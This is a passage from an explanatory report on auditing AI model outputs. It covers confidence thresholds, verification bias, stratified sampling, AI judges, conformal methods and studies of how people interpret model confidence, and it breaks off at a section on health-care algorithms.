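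Longer work takes far longer to check. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts, but Lijo calculates that having an expert review every attempt would limit the overall speedup to 3.6 times, even if every attempt were good enough to use.

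Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human professional's only 39% of the time. OpenAI estimates that if experts try the model once and redo the rest from scratch, they work 1.12 times as fast as without it. If confidence figures halved the review time, the same formula would raise this only to about 1.32 times, because most of the remaining time goes into redoing work that the model got wrong.

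## Auditing the answers that no one reads

If staff check only low-confidence outputs, the institution never learns how often the accepted ones are wrong. In the example of 10,000 records, staff check the 4,000 with a confidence of 0.95 or 0.70 and find 575 errors.

| Records | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked (confidence 0.95 or 0.70) | 575 | 3,425 | 4,000 |
| Accepted (confidence 0.99) | unknown | unknown | 6,000 |

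Staff have found 91% of all the errors if the accepted records are 99% right, which is the model's figure, but only 61% if they are 94% right. The table does not show which is true, and a manager who counted only the known errors would wrongly conclude that the threshold had sent every error to a person.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a cut-off, so researchers know little about cancer in the men below it. A study of only the biopsied patients makes the test look more sensitive and less specific than it is, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 145 investigations from the late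 1970s found unrecognized verification bias in 26%.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a widely used correction in 1983. For each test result, it applies the share of verified patients who have the disease to the unverified patients, according to *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. To use this correction, the institution would have to check some accepted records. If staff check 300 at random and 18 are wrong, the error rate is 6%, which implies about 360 errors among the 6,000. But if staff choose the 300 because clients complained about them, the estimate will probably be far too high.

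The correction is also unreliable when errors are rare, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found for tests with few false negatives. Suppose 1% of the 6,000 accepted records are wrong and staff check 100 records. They have a 37% chance of finding no errors, which would imply that all 6,000 are right. Finding two would imply 120 errors, twice the true number.

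Systems that adjust their own thresholds can also miss their confident mistakes. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a small model that passes difficult questions to a larger one, which passes the most uncertain to a person. Feedback improves the thresholds, but the design assumes that the system learns the true answer only when a person handles the case, so it gets no direct evidence of the mistakes it makes confidently.

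### Sampling within confidence groups

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to use confidence in an audit without trusting it. The auditor sorts all the outputs into groups by confidence, checks a random sample from each group, and combines the results:

estimated accuracy = Σⱼ πⱼ × (share right in the sample from group j)

where πⱼ is group j's share of all outputs. The next table applies this to the 10,000 records, with 200 checks and a top group that is really only 94% right.

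| Confidence | Share of records (πⱼ) | Checked | Found right | πⱼ × share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 120 | 113 | 0.565 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 50 | 47 | 0.235 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 30 | 21 | 0.105 |

The estimate is 0.905, close to the true accuracy of 0.9065 and well below the model's average confidence of 0.9365.

The method works even if the model is badly miscalibrated, because it uses the confidence figures only to sort records into groups. On average, a random sample from each group has the same share of right answers as the whole group, and the institution knows the exact group sizes. If the confidence figures were pure noise, the estimate would still be right on average, but sorting the records would not make it more precise.

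With 200 checks spread over all three groups, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so it could easily miss a 3-point gap. An institution that already checks everything in the lower two groups can do much better by using all 200 audits on the accepted records. It should find about 12 errors if the group is 94% right and about two if it is 99% right. The audit would cost $1,000, while the extra 300 errors cost $60,000. The held-back sample at the Bureau of Labor Statistics can serve the same purpose.

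Choi and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had answered 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They knew every right answer but revealed only a sample to the estimator, and repeated this 5,000 times for each sampling design. With 200 revealed answers, the typical error (the root mean square) was 4.56 percentage points when each confidence group got the same number of checks and 2.46 points when each got checks in proportion to its size.

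Equal allocation did badly because most of the answers had similar confidence. Suppose one of five groups contains 90% of the answers, and 85% of those are right. An equal split gives that group 40 of the 200 checks, and the group alone adds an error of about 5 points to the estimate. If it got 180 checks instead, it would add about 2.4 points.

Confidence contributes less than the drop from 4.56 to 2.46 suggests. A plain random sample of 200 answers, without groups, would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Sorting by confidence reduced the number of checks needed by about a fifth, and equal allocation was worse than ignoring confidence. In theory, the best design gives more checks to groups whose accuracy is closer to 50%, but this lowered the error only to 2.41 points and requires knowing each group's accuracy in advance.

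The models in the study needed an audit that doesn't depend on calibration. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated on MMLU-Pro, while several others were strongly overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, all eight models were overconfident. Sonnet 5's average confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. The study limited the length of the answers, so the models might have done better with more room to reason.

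### Using an AI judge

A second model, instead of a person, could mark the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations either treat such a model's verdicts as the truth or correct them only with rough methods.

Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, and a judge approves 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge approves 0.95 × 80% + 0.40 × 20% = 84% of the answers, so its verdicts overstate the model's accuracy by four points. An institution that knows both approval rates can correct for this:

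accuracy = (share approved − approval rate for wrong answers) / (approval rate for right answers − approval rate for wrong answers)

Here that gives (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.80. But the institution needs human labels to measure the two approval rates, and dividing by 0.55 magnifies any error in them. Although this judge assesses 88% of the answers correctly, Choi and colleagues' formula implies that using it would require about one and a half times as many human labels as a random audit with the same precision.

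Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the other seven, for a total of 56 pairings. On MMLU-Pro, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings. The largest reduction, about 31%, came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but the audit would have needed four times as many labels. On MMMU-Pro, no pairing reduced the number of labels needed.

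The cost of running the judge reduces the savings further. For the six successful pairings, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pairing. Testing the judge also requires the right mix of correct and incorrect answers, and these results favor the judge because they leave out the work of finding the incorrect ones.

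An AI judge can be poor at measuring accuracy and still be good at finding errors. In the example above, the judge would reject 160 of 1,000 answers, and 120 of those rejected would be wrong. Staff who checked only those 160 would find 60% of the errors. They would still need a random audit to learn that about 10% of the approved answers are wrong.

### How many checks it takes to certify a threshold

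An institution that finds no errors in a random sample of about 300 accepted outputs can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all accepted outputs are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs would all be right is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Lonkar's figure for financial documents comes from this calculation.

If the institution wants to allow for a few errors, it needs a larger sample.

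| Errors found | Sample needed to claim an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The institution has to choose its row before it starts. If staff find an error in the first 299 answers and then extend the sample to 473, they give the model a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The number of checks required barely depends on how many outputs the model produces, but it depends heavily on the error limit. About 300 checks are enough for 6,000 accepted records or for 600,000, so the share that must be checked falls as volume grows. With no errors found, a 5% limit requires 59 checks and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995.

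A good model can also fail the test. If 0.5% of the accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 299 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. To pass routinely with this sample size, a model needs an error rate well below the limit. The top group of the 10,000 records, at exactly 1%, would almost always fail.

Auditors' mistakes matter more when errors are rare. Suppose auditors catch 90% of errors but wrongly mark 1% of correct outputs as errors. If 99% of the outputs are correct, the auditors would report an error rate of about 1.9%, and more than half of the errors they reported would be false alarms. Having a second person check each reported error would remove most of the false alarms.

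If an institution uses the same sample to try 50 thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes, it may pick one that passed by luck. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids this by testing the strictest threshold first, loosening it step by step until one fails, and keeping the last one that passed. Because the first failure ends the search, the chance of certifying a bad threshold stays within the chosen limit.

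The required sample size also depends heavily on the statistical formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, adds a safety margin to the observed error rate that depends only on the sample size. In the version Kotte uses, certifying an error rate of at most 1% at 90% confidence takes about 15,000 accepted outputs without an error, compared with 230 using the exact calculation.

No formula helps if the model makes too many errors to begin with. Kotte shows that if a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the institution wants at most a share α wrong among those it accepts, it must withhold at least

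(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. For the 10,000 records, with 6.35% wrong and a 1% limit, the minimum is 5.4%. Only confidence figures that ranked every wrong record below every right one could achieve that. The example's figures send 40% of the records to staff, so most of the checking there is due to imperfect discrimination.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of models, tasks, confidence scores and error limits, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. With limits below 20%, the most successful method certified only 80 combinations. Many of the models made too many errors. On one set of trivia questions the average error rate was 44%, so at a 10% limit an institution would have to withhold at least 38% of the answers.

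### Conformal selection

Conformal methods set a threshold from marked cases and guarantee an error limit without assuming that the model's confidence is calibrated. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply one of these methods, conformal selection, to language models. It works as follows:

1. Collect cases with known answers and split them at random into a training set and a calibration set.
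2. Use the training set to build a predictor that scores how likely an output is to be right, from the model's confidence or other evidence.
3. Score every calibration case and every new case.
4. For each new case, count the *wrong* calibration cases that scored at least as high. Add 1, and divide by the number of calibration cases plus 1. The result is the case's p-value.
5. Sort the new cases from the lowest p-value to the highest. With m new cases and an error limit α, find the last position k where the p-value is at most αk/m, and accept all the cases up to that position.

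Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, five new ones and an error limit of 10%.

| Position k | Wrong calibration cases scoring as high | p-value | Limit αk/m | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | accept |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | accept |
| 3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | accept |
| 4 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | send to a person |
| 5 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | send to a person |

The p-value works because a wrong new output is of the same kind as the wrong outputs in the calibration set. It is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking, so it will seldom score higher than nearly all of them. A poor predictor does not break the guarantee, but it means the institution will accept few outputs.

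The guarantee is that the share of wrong outputs among the accepted ones averages at most 10% over many repetitions, but the share can be higher in any single batch. An audit of 299 outputs supports a different claim, about the error rate at one fixed threshold.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two older open models, and the error rate stayed within every limit they set. With a 5% limit, they could accept about half of the right answers from Llama 2 13B but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. They also tried accepting every answer that the model rated at least 95% likely to be right, but this let through too many errors and accepted fewer of the right answers. A few hundred marked cases were enough for the conformal method to work well.

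They then applied it to computer-written reports on chest X-rays, and the error rate again stayed within the limits. But the guarantee covers only errors as the researchers defined them. A program compared each report with a radiologist's on 14 findings, and a report counted as right if at least 12 matched. A hospital that used this definition could receive a report that counts as right but misses a collapsed lung.

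A related method, conformal risk control, picks the most lenient threshold that would still meet the limit if the next case were as bad as possible. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal Risk Control* that this works if tightening the threshold can never increase the loss on any case. The share of *all* outputs that are both accepted and wrong meets this condition. With 999 marked cases and a 1% limit, the institution can use the most lenient threshold that accepts at most nine errors, because an error on the next case would bring the total to 10 in 1,000.

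The error rate among *accepted* outputs does not meet the condition, because a stricter threshold can raise it. If one of ten accepted answers is wrong and a stricter threshold removes a right one, the error rate rises from 10% to about 11%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) adapts the method to this case, but its guarantee holds only as the number of marked cases becomes very large. In tests with a 15% limit on the error rate, the method accepted 46.2% of answers to questions about short passages, of which 14.3% were wrong, and 58.7% of answers to medical questions, of which 13.8% were wrong.

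All the conformal guarantees here assume that new cases resemble the marked ones, or more exactly that every ordering of the new and marked cases was equally likely. A new form, a new type of client or a software update can break this assumption. When Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. In these tests, the model's overall error rate on the new data was above the limit. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't help, but a monitor given the right answer to every case correctly certified none of the 16. An institution rarely has the right answer to every case, so it has to keep sampling.

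### Combining cheap and costly checks

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) build continuous sampling into the checking procedure. They distinguish weak verification, such as a score from another model, from strong verification, such as a careful human review. The weak check takes few resources, so every answer gets one, and the procedure must determine when to add the strong check.

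If the weak score is calibrated, the best policy provably has two thresholds. The system rejects answers that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest for a strong check. Rejecting an answer usually means asking the model to try again. Rejection adds a third option to the skip-or-check rule and spares people from reading answers that are almost certainly wrong.

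The algorithm doesn't rely on calibration, because it learns the thresholds as it goes. It also sends a small random share of the answers that look clearly good or clearly bad for a strong check. Without these random checks, the system could accept nearly everything and never detect its mistakes.

Suppose the aim is to accept at most 5% of the wrong answers. When a strong check shows that an answer was wrong, the algorithm raises the upper threshold by 0.95 of a step if the answer was in the accepted range, or lowers it by 0.05 of a step if it was in the middle range. These movements balance when 5% of the wrong answers are in the accepted range. If only one in ten accepted answers gets a strong check, the algorithm makes the upward step ten times as large to compensate for errors among the unchecked answers.

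In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a language model proposed one digit at a time. When every digit got a strong check, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1% and used 2.87, or 46% fewer. With weak checks alone, it solved 33.6%. The algorithm saved fewer checks and lost more accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less informative. The model solved 60% of those using two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% using 2.8.

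The guarantee doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, which is an advantage over conformal methods, but in exchange it is very loose. After 1,000 wrong answers, with a random check of one in ten, the formula still allows the error rate to exceed its target by more than 30 percentage points, though the observed rates were much closer to their targets. The target also limits the share of wrong answers that the system accepts, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For the 10,000 records, accepting 5% of the 635 wrong ones would leave about 32 errors. The method also treats the strong check as always right, although human reviewers make mistakes.

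### What to check first

Sometimes an institution can't afford all the checks that would pay for themselves, as when staff who can make 4,000 checks receive 100,000 records from the model. The obvious approach is to start with the records most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should also consider whether they can fix the error. They rank answers by

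review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost of review

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of overstating what a study covered, and another has a 50% chance of containing a wrong number. Park and colleagues give the number a repairability of 1, because it is easy to correct from the source table, and an impact of 1. They give the overstated claim an impact of 2 but a repairability of 0.09, because the source may not show exactly how to rewrite it. Multiplying probability, repairability and impact gives a review value of 0.5 for the number and 0.16 for the claim, so the number is reviewed first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

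The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and reviewers could check 20%, or 144. Ranking answers by risk alone and ranking them by review value were equally good at finding errors, since almost every answer selected by either method was wrong. But reviewers could use the source data to fix only about 43 of the errors selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. As a result, 88.1% of all wrong answers remained unfixed with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the review-value ranking.

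Part of that difference could come from how each ranking estimated the type of error. In a cleaner comparison, Park and colleagues kept the same risk scores and multiplied them by repairability alone. This cut the share of wrong answers left unfixed from 76.7% to 60.0%, the lowest possible with 144 reviews.

However, the researchers built the benchmark themselves, and its design favors their method. They created the wrong answers, assigned a repairability to each type of error, and used related rules to decide which errors counted as fixed. No one reviewed or repaired the answers in the main test. When the researchers raised the assumed values behind the repairability scores by 0.2, their method's advantage disappeared (88.8% unfixed, against 88.1% for risk alone).

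The review-value ranking also left more serious errors in place. Weighted by impact, the share of wrong answers that nobody reviewed rose from 55% to 67%, and in one run the ranking skipped every overstated claim. The benchmark gives no credit for withholding an answer that a reviewer can't fix. In an office, stopping a misleading claim from going out may be worth more than correcting a number, so repairability should count for less where reviewers can withhold answers.

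Any ranking brings back verification bias, because staff never see the records at the bottom of the queue. An institution with 4,000 checks for 100,000 records could use 300 of them on a random sample of the 60,000 records with 0.99 confidence. It would then fail to prevent about $18,000 in errors at the top of the queue. But if the accuracy of those 60,000 records fell from 99% to 94%, the extra errors would cost $600,000, and only the random sample would reveal the drop.

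## How people read a model's confidence

An institution can have software compare a model's confidence figure with a review threshold, then accept the record or send it to a person. The software treats every record at 0.96 the same way. The institution can instead show the figure to a reader, who decides how far to trust the answer. The result then depends on the reader's interpretation as well as the model's calibration. Most people who use a chatbot see no figure and have to judge its confidence from its prose.

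### What users believe about a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) compared three models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They showed 301 people in the United States the questions and the models' answers and explanations, but not the probabilities. Each person estimated the chance that the model's answer was right on each of 40 questions.

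In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The second row of the table gives their results, and the third row gives results from a later experiment.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5: ECE | AUROC | PaLM 2: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4o mini: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| Users', default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.165 | 0.593 |
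| Users', matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between users and the model the calibration gap, and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. With default explanations, users generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

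The choice of questions may explain part of the calibration gap. The researchers wanted examples at every level of model confidence, so they included unusually many hard questions. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions users saw. A user who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because users and models judged the same questions.

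In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations came in three lengths, with medians of 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5. Users were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them find errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was. An office that asks its model to justify every answer at length could therefore increase its staff's trust in the answers without helping them catch more mistakes.

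### Hedging the doubtful answers

The wording in the second experiment did not depend on the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of linking them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. Matching narrowed the calibration gap by about 71% and the discrimination gap by 65% for GPT-3.5, but by only 48% and 35% for PaLM 2.

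These results somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's users had an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20, both still better than with default explanations. Nobody in the experiment used a model that hedged consistently, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on the hedges or to ignore them.

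Users' own answers didn't improve either. In the multiple-choice tests, users also picked their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, users were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Matched wording helped them see which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to correct them.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) got a more discouraging result in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They measured "error verifiability", or how well a model's explanation helps a reader judge whether its answer is right. Their score weights right and wrong answers equally, and does the same for answers that a reader would judge correctly and incorrectly without the explanation. Judging at random scores 0.5.

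The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence, rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure, and varied the share they rewrote from none to all. If low confidence identified the errors, the score should have peaked somewhere in between. In most cases it peaked at none or all, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

Poor discrimination explains this. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and the model hedges the 30 it is least confident about. If its confidence carries no information about which answers are right, those 30 will include about 6 wrong answers and 24 right ones. A reader who used to accept every answer and now rejects the hedged ones catches 30% of the errors but also rejects 30% of the right answers, so a score that weights the two percentages equally doesn't change.

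Even when a model's confidence is informative, using it to filter out errors can also remove many valid answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which confidence is well calibrated, but cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers.

The two studies of hedging probably found different results because the models in the first had fairly informative confidence (AUROCs of about 0.75) on questions chosen to cover the whole range of confidence. The studies also used different raters. Zhu and colleagues mostly used three AI models as readers, after comparing them with 19 undergraduates on 40 mathematics answers. Agreement was moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one.

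Adding information worked better than changing the tone. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare an answer with other attempts at the same problem and point out where they differed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text. These methods raised the score by 0.02 to 0.09 for all three small models tested. A reader who sees "this date is wrong" knows which claim to correct, unlike one who sees only "I am not sure".

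### Whether a displayed figure improves decisions

A number is less ambiguous than a hedge, but it doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave 72 online workers eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made a prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Half the workers also saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

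Workers who saw the model's confidence switched to the model's prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, while workers who didn't see it switched at about the same rate whatever the confidence. But seeing the confidence didn't significantly change the accuracy of their final predictions.

The workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. There were only two possible answers, so whenever a worker and the model disagreed, one of them was right, and at every level it was more often the model. Trusting the model less at low confidence therefore couldn't raise accuracy on average, unless workers could tell in which disagreements they were right. At high confidence, they mostly agreed with the model already. A low confidence figure is useful when the reader has information that the model lacks.

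Zhang and colleagues distinguish automation bias (relying too much on a machine) from algorithm aversion (abandoning it after seeing it make mistakes). A confidence score can worsen either. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 28 health-care professionals made breast cancer decisions with an AI's help. High confidence scores made them trust the AI more, rely on it too much and diagnose less accurately. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with it.

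People also reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on a difficult task when working alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy (48.8%) but made participants more confident.

Using an AI system can make professionals more confident without clearly making them more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. Their accuracy didn't improve significantly, but their confidence in their diagnoses did. Confidence rose most among the seven junior clinicians, from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5, while the senior clinicians checked the system's output more actively. A study this small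 could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

More detailed uncertainty figures can reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, some saw a figure for each step of the reasoning, some saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and the rest saw no uncertainty information. Highlighted words made people agree with the model more. Figures for each step made people search the web and open the sources less often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The three displays used different graphics and different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these effects.

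Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but an explanation of its uncertainty changed neither their overall confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but that the quality of its explanation considerably affected whether they did.

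### Adjusting the figure to the reader

If people misread accurate confidence figures, inaccurate ones might lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting income. They first modeled how people respond to an AI's advice, then used that model to choose a way of displaying the AI's confidence that would make people's final answers more accurate. The display used the curve from Platt scaling, but fitted it to the person's accuracy instead of the AI's. If the curve's input were the log odds and both its parameters were 1, a confidence of 0.7 would appear as 0.86 and one of 0.9 as 0.96.

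In the main test, with 50 Americans per task, the exaggerated display improved final accuracy on nearly every task. In a repeat with 100 people in Britain, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants. It was correct for 90% of the paintings, while people alone managed 64%, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. This probably explains the gain. Exaggerated confidence could do harm with a weaker adviser or a more expert reader. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

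Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, started from a theory of why people misread probabilities. According to prospect theory, an influential account of how people make risky choices, people treat a probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, the value the researchers used for Americans, 90% feels like 79% and 99% feels like 95%. If clerks discounted confidence this way, they would treat the 6,000 records at 0.99 as below the 0.975 review threshold and check them all, whereas software would accept them.

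The researchers tested forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. Calibrating the rain model cut its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions still didn't match the forecasts. Adjusting the displayed probabilities to offset how people distort them, so that a 79% chance appears as roughly 90%, made decisions follow the forecasts significantly more closely. Participants reported about the same trust in every version of the model, so asking staff whether they trust a figure may reveal little about how they use it.

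A reader who interprets every probability correctly can still have trouble combining a calibrated figure with their own judgment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that this can happen when the figure is calibrated overall but not within each level of the reader's confidence. Here is an invented example with 400 patients.

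| Doctor's own confidence that the patient is ill | AI's figure is 40% | AI's figure is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 100 are ill | 75 of 100 are ill |
| High | 70 of 100 are ill | 45 of 100 are ill |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it gives a 40% chance of being ill are ill, as are 120 of the 200 it gives a 60% chance. The doctor's confidence is informative too. If treatment is right for any group in which more than half are ill, the best policy makes the right decision for 290 patients, but it requires a confident doctor to treat patients at 40% and not those at 60%. A doctor who sensibly treats a higher AI estimate as a stronger reason to treat can make the right decision for at most 280.

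The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the reader's confidence. It would then give these four groups 10%, 75%, 70% and 45%, and the doctor could simply follow the figure. This requires readers to record their own confidence before they see the AI's.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the theory on 703 people who guessed the colors of cards with help from a calibrated AI. Among players whose first guess was poor, those whose confidence aligned better with the AI's ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often, but they had also seen different cards from the others. When the researchers recalibrated the AI but kept the cards the same, the improvement was about 2 points.

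An institution that adjusts confidence figures for its readers should store the originals separately. If its software compared exaggerated figures with the review threshold, it would accept records that someone ought to check.

### Confidence in one's own checking

Reviewers can also misjudge how well they check. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Across the surveys' four mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, respondents' belief that their solution was right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, and their belief that they could prove it right exceeded their accuracy by about 21 points.

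The evidence is weak because the study had no control group and recruited whoever was available. The percentages also don't all fit the same number of respondents (95.2% is 20 of 21, while 47.8% is 11 of 23), so part of the decline may come from comparing different groups. Still, institutions shouldn't assume that a reviewer who feels able to verify an answer has verified it.

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a system that drafts reviews of scientific literature and requires a researcher to approve its work at several stages. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. Some might be more careful in practice with a review under their own name, but a mandatory checkpoint does not ensure that anyone checks the work before clicking "approve".

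### When errors are rare

When software uses the confidence figure to route records, no one has to interpret the figure to decide which ones to check, but a person still has to check the records that the software sends. The institution can hide the figure from the checker so that a 95% doesn't discourage a careful look. The checker then loses a possible hint about where to look, but still knows that the record was flagged as doubtful.

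The experiments on displayed confidence are limited evidence of how people check long runs of correct records. In the experiments by Steyvers, Zhang and Villavicencio and their colleagues, the AI was wrong on between 25% and 50% of the questions, whereas 6% of the 10,000 records are wrong, and perhaps 1% of the accepted ones. Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The same may well be true of errors in documents.

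Routing helps with this at first because it concentrates the errors. Staff who check the 4,000 doubtful records find an error in about one in seven, compared with one in 16 if they checked everything. But if the model improved until every group had a tenth as many errors, only the 1,500 least confident records would be worth checking, and one in 33 of those would be wrong.

Random audits of accepted records are the most vulnerable to inattention, since an auditor may read a hundred correct records for each wrong one. Missed errors then make the model look better than it is. Finding no errors in 299 records supports the claim that the error rate is below 1% only if the auditor catches every error. An auditor who misses half the errors would need to find none in 598 records to support the same claim.

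An institution can estimate what share of errors an auditor catches by planting some. Suppose it adds 20 records with known mistakes to an audit and the auditor catches 15. The auditor then catches roughly 75% of errors, and the institution should divide the error rate found among the real records by 0.75. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so it makes sense to combine the results of several audits. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the model's own, and each batch should contain only a few, because planting many would make errors more common than usual and could make the auditor more alert.

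## Two health-care algorithms whose scores misled their users

Staff can use a score exactly as its maker intended and still make bad decisions. The score may have matched outcomes where the maker tested it but not in the hospital that bought it, or it may accurately predict something other than what the hospital needs to know. Two algorithms widely used in American health care had these problems, which can arise without deliberate misreporting (the risk discussed in "Scoring and training models to admit when they do not know").

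### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

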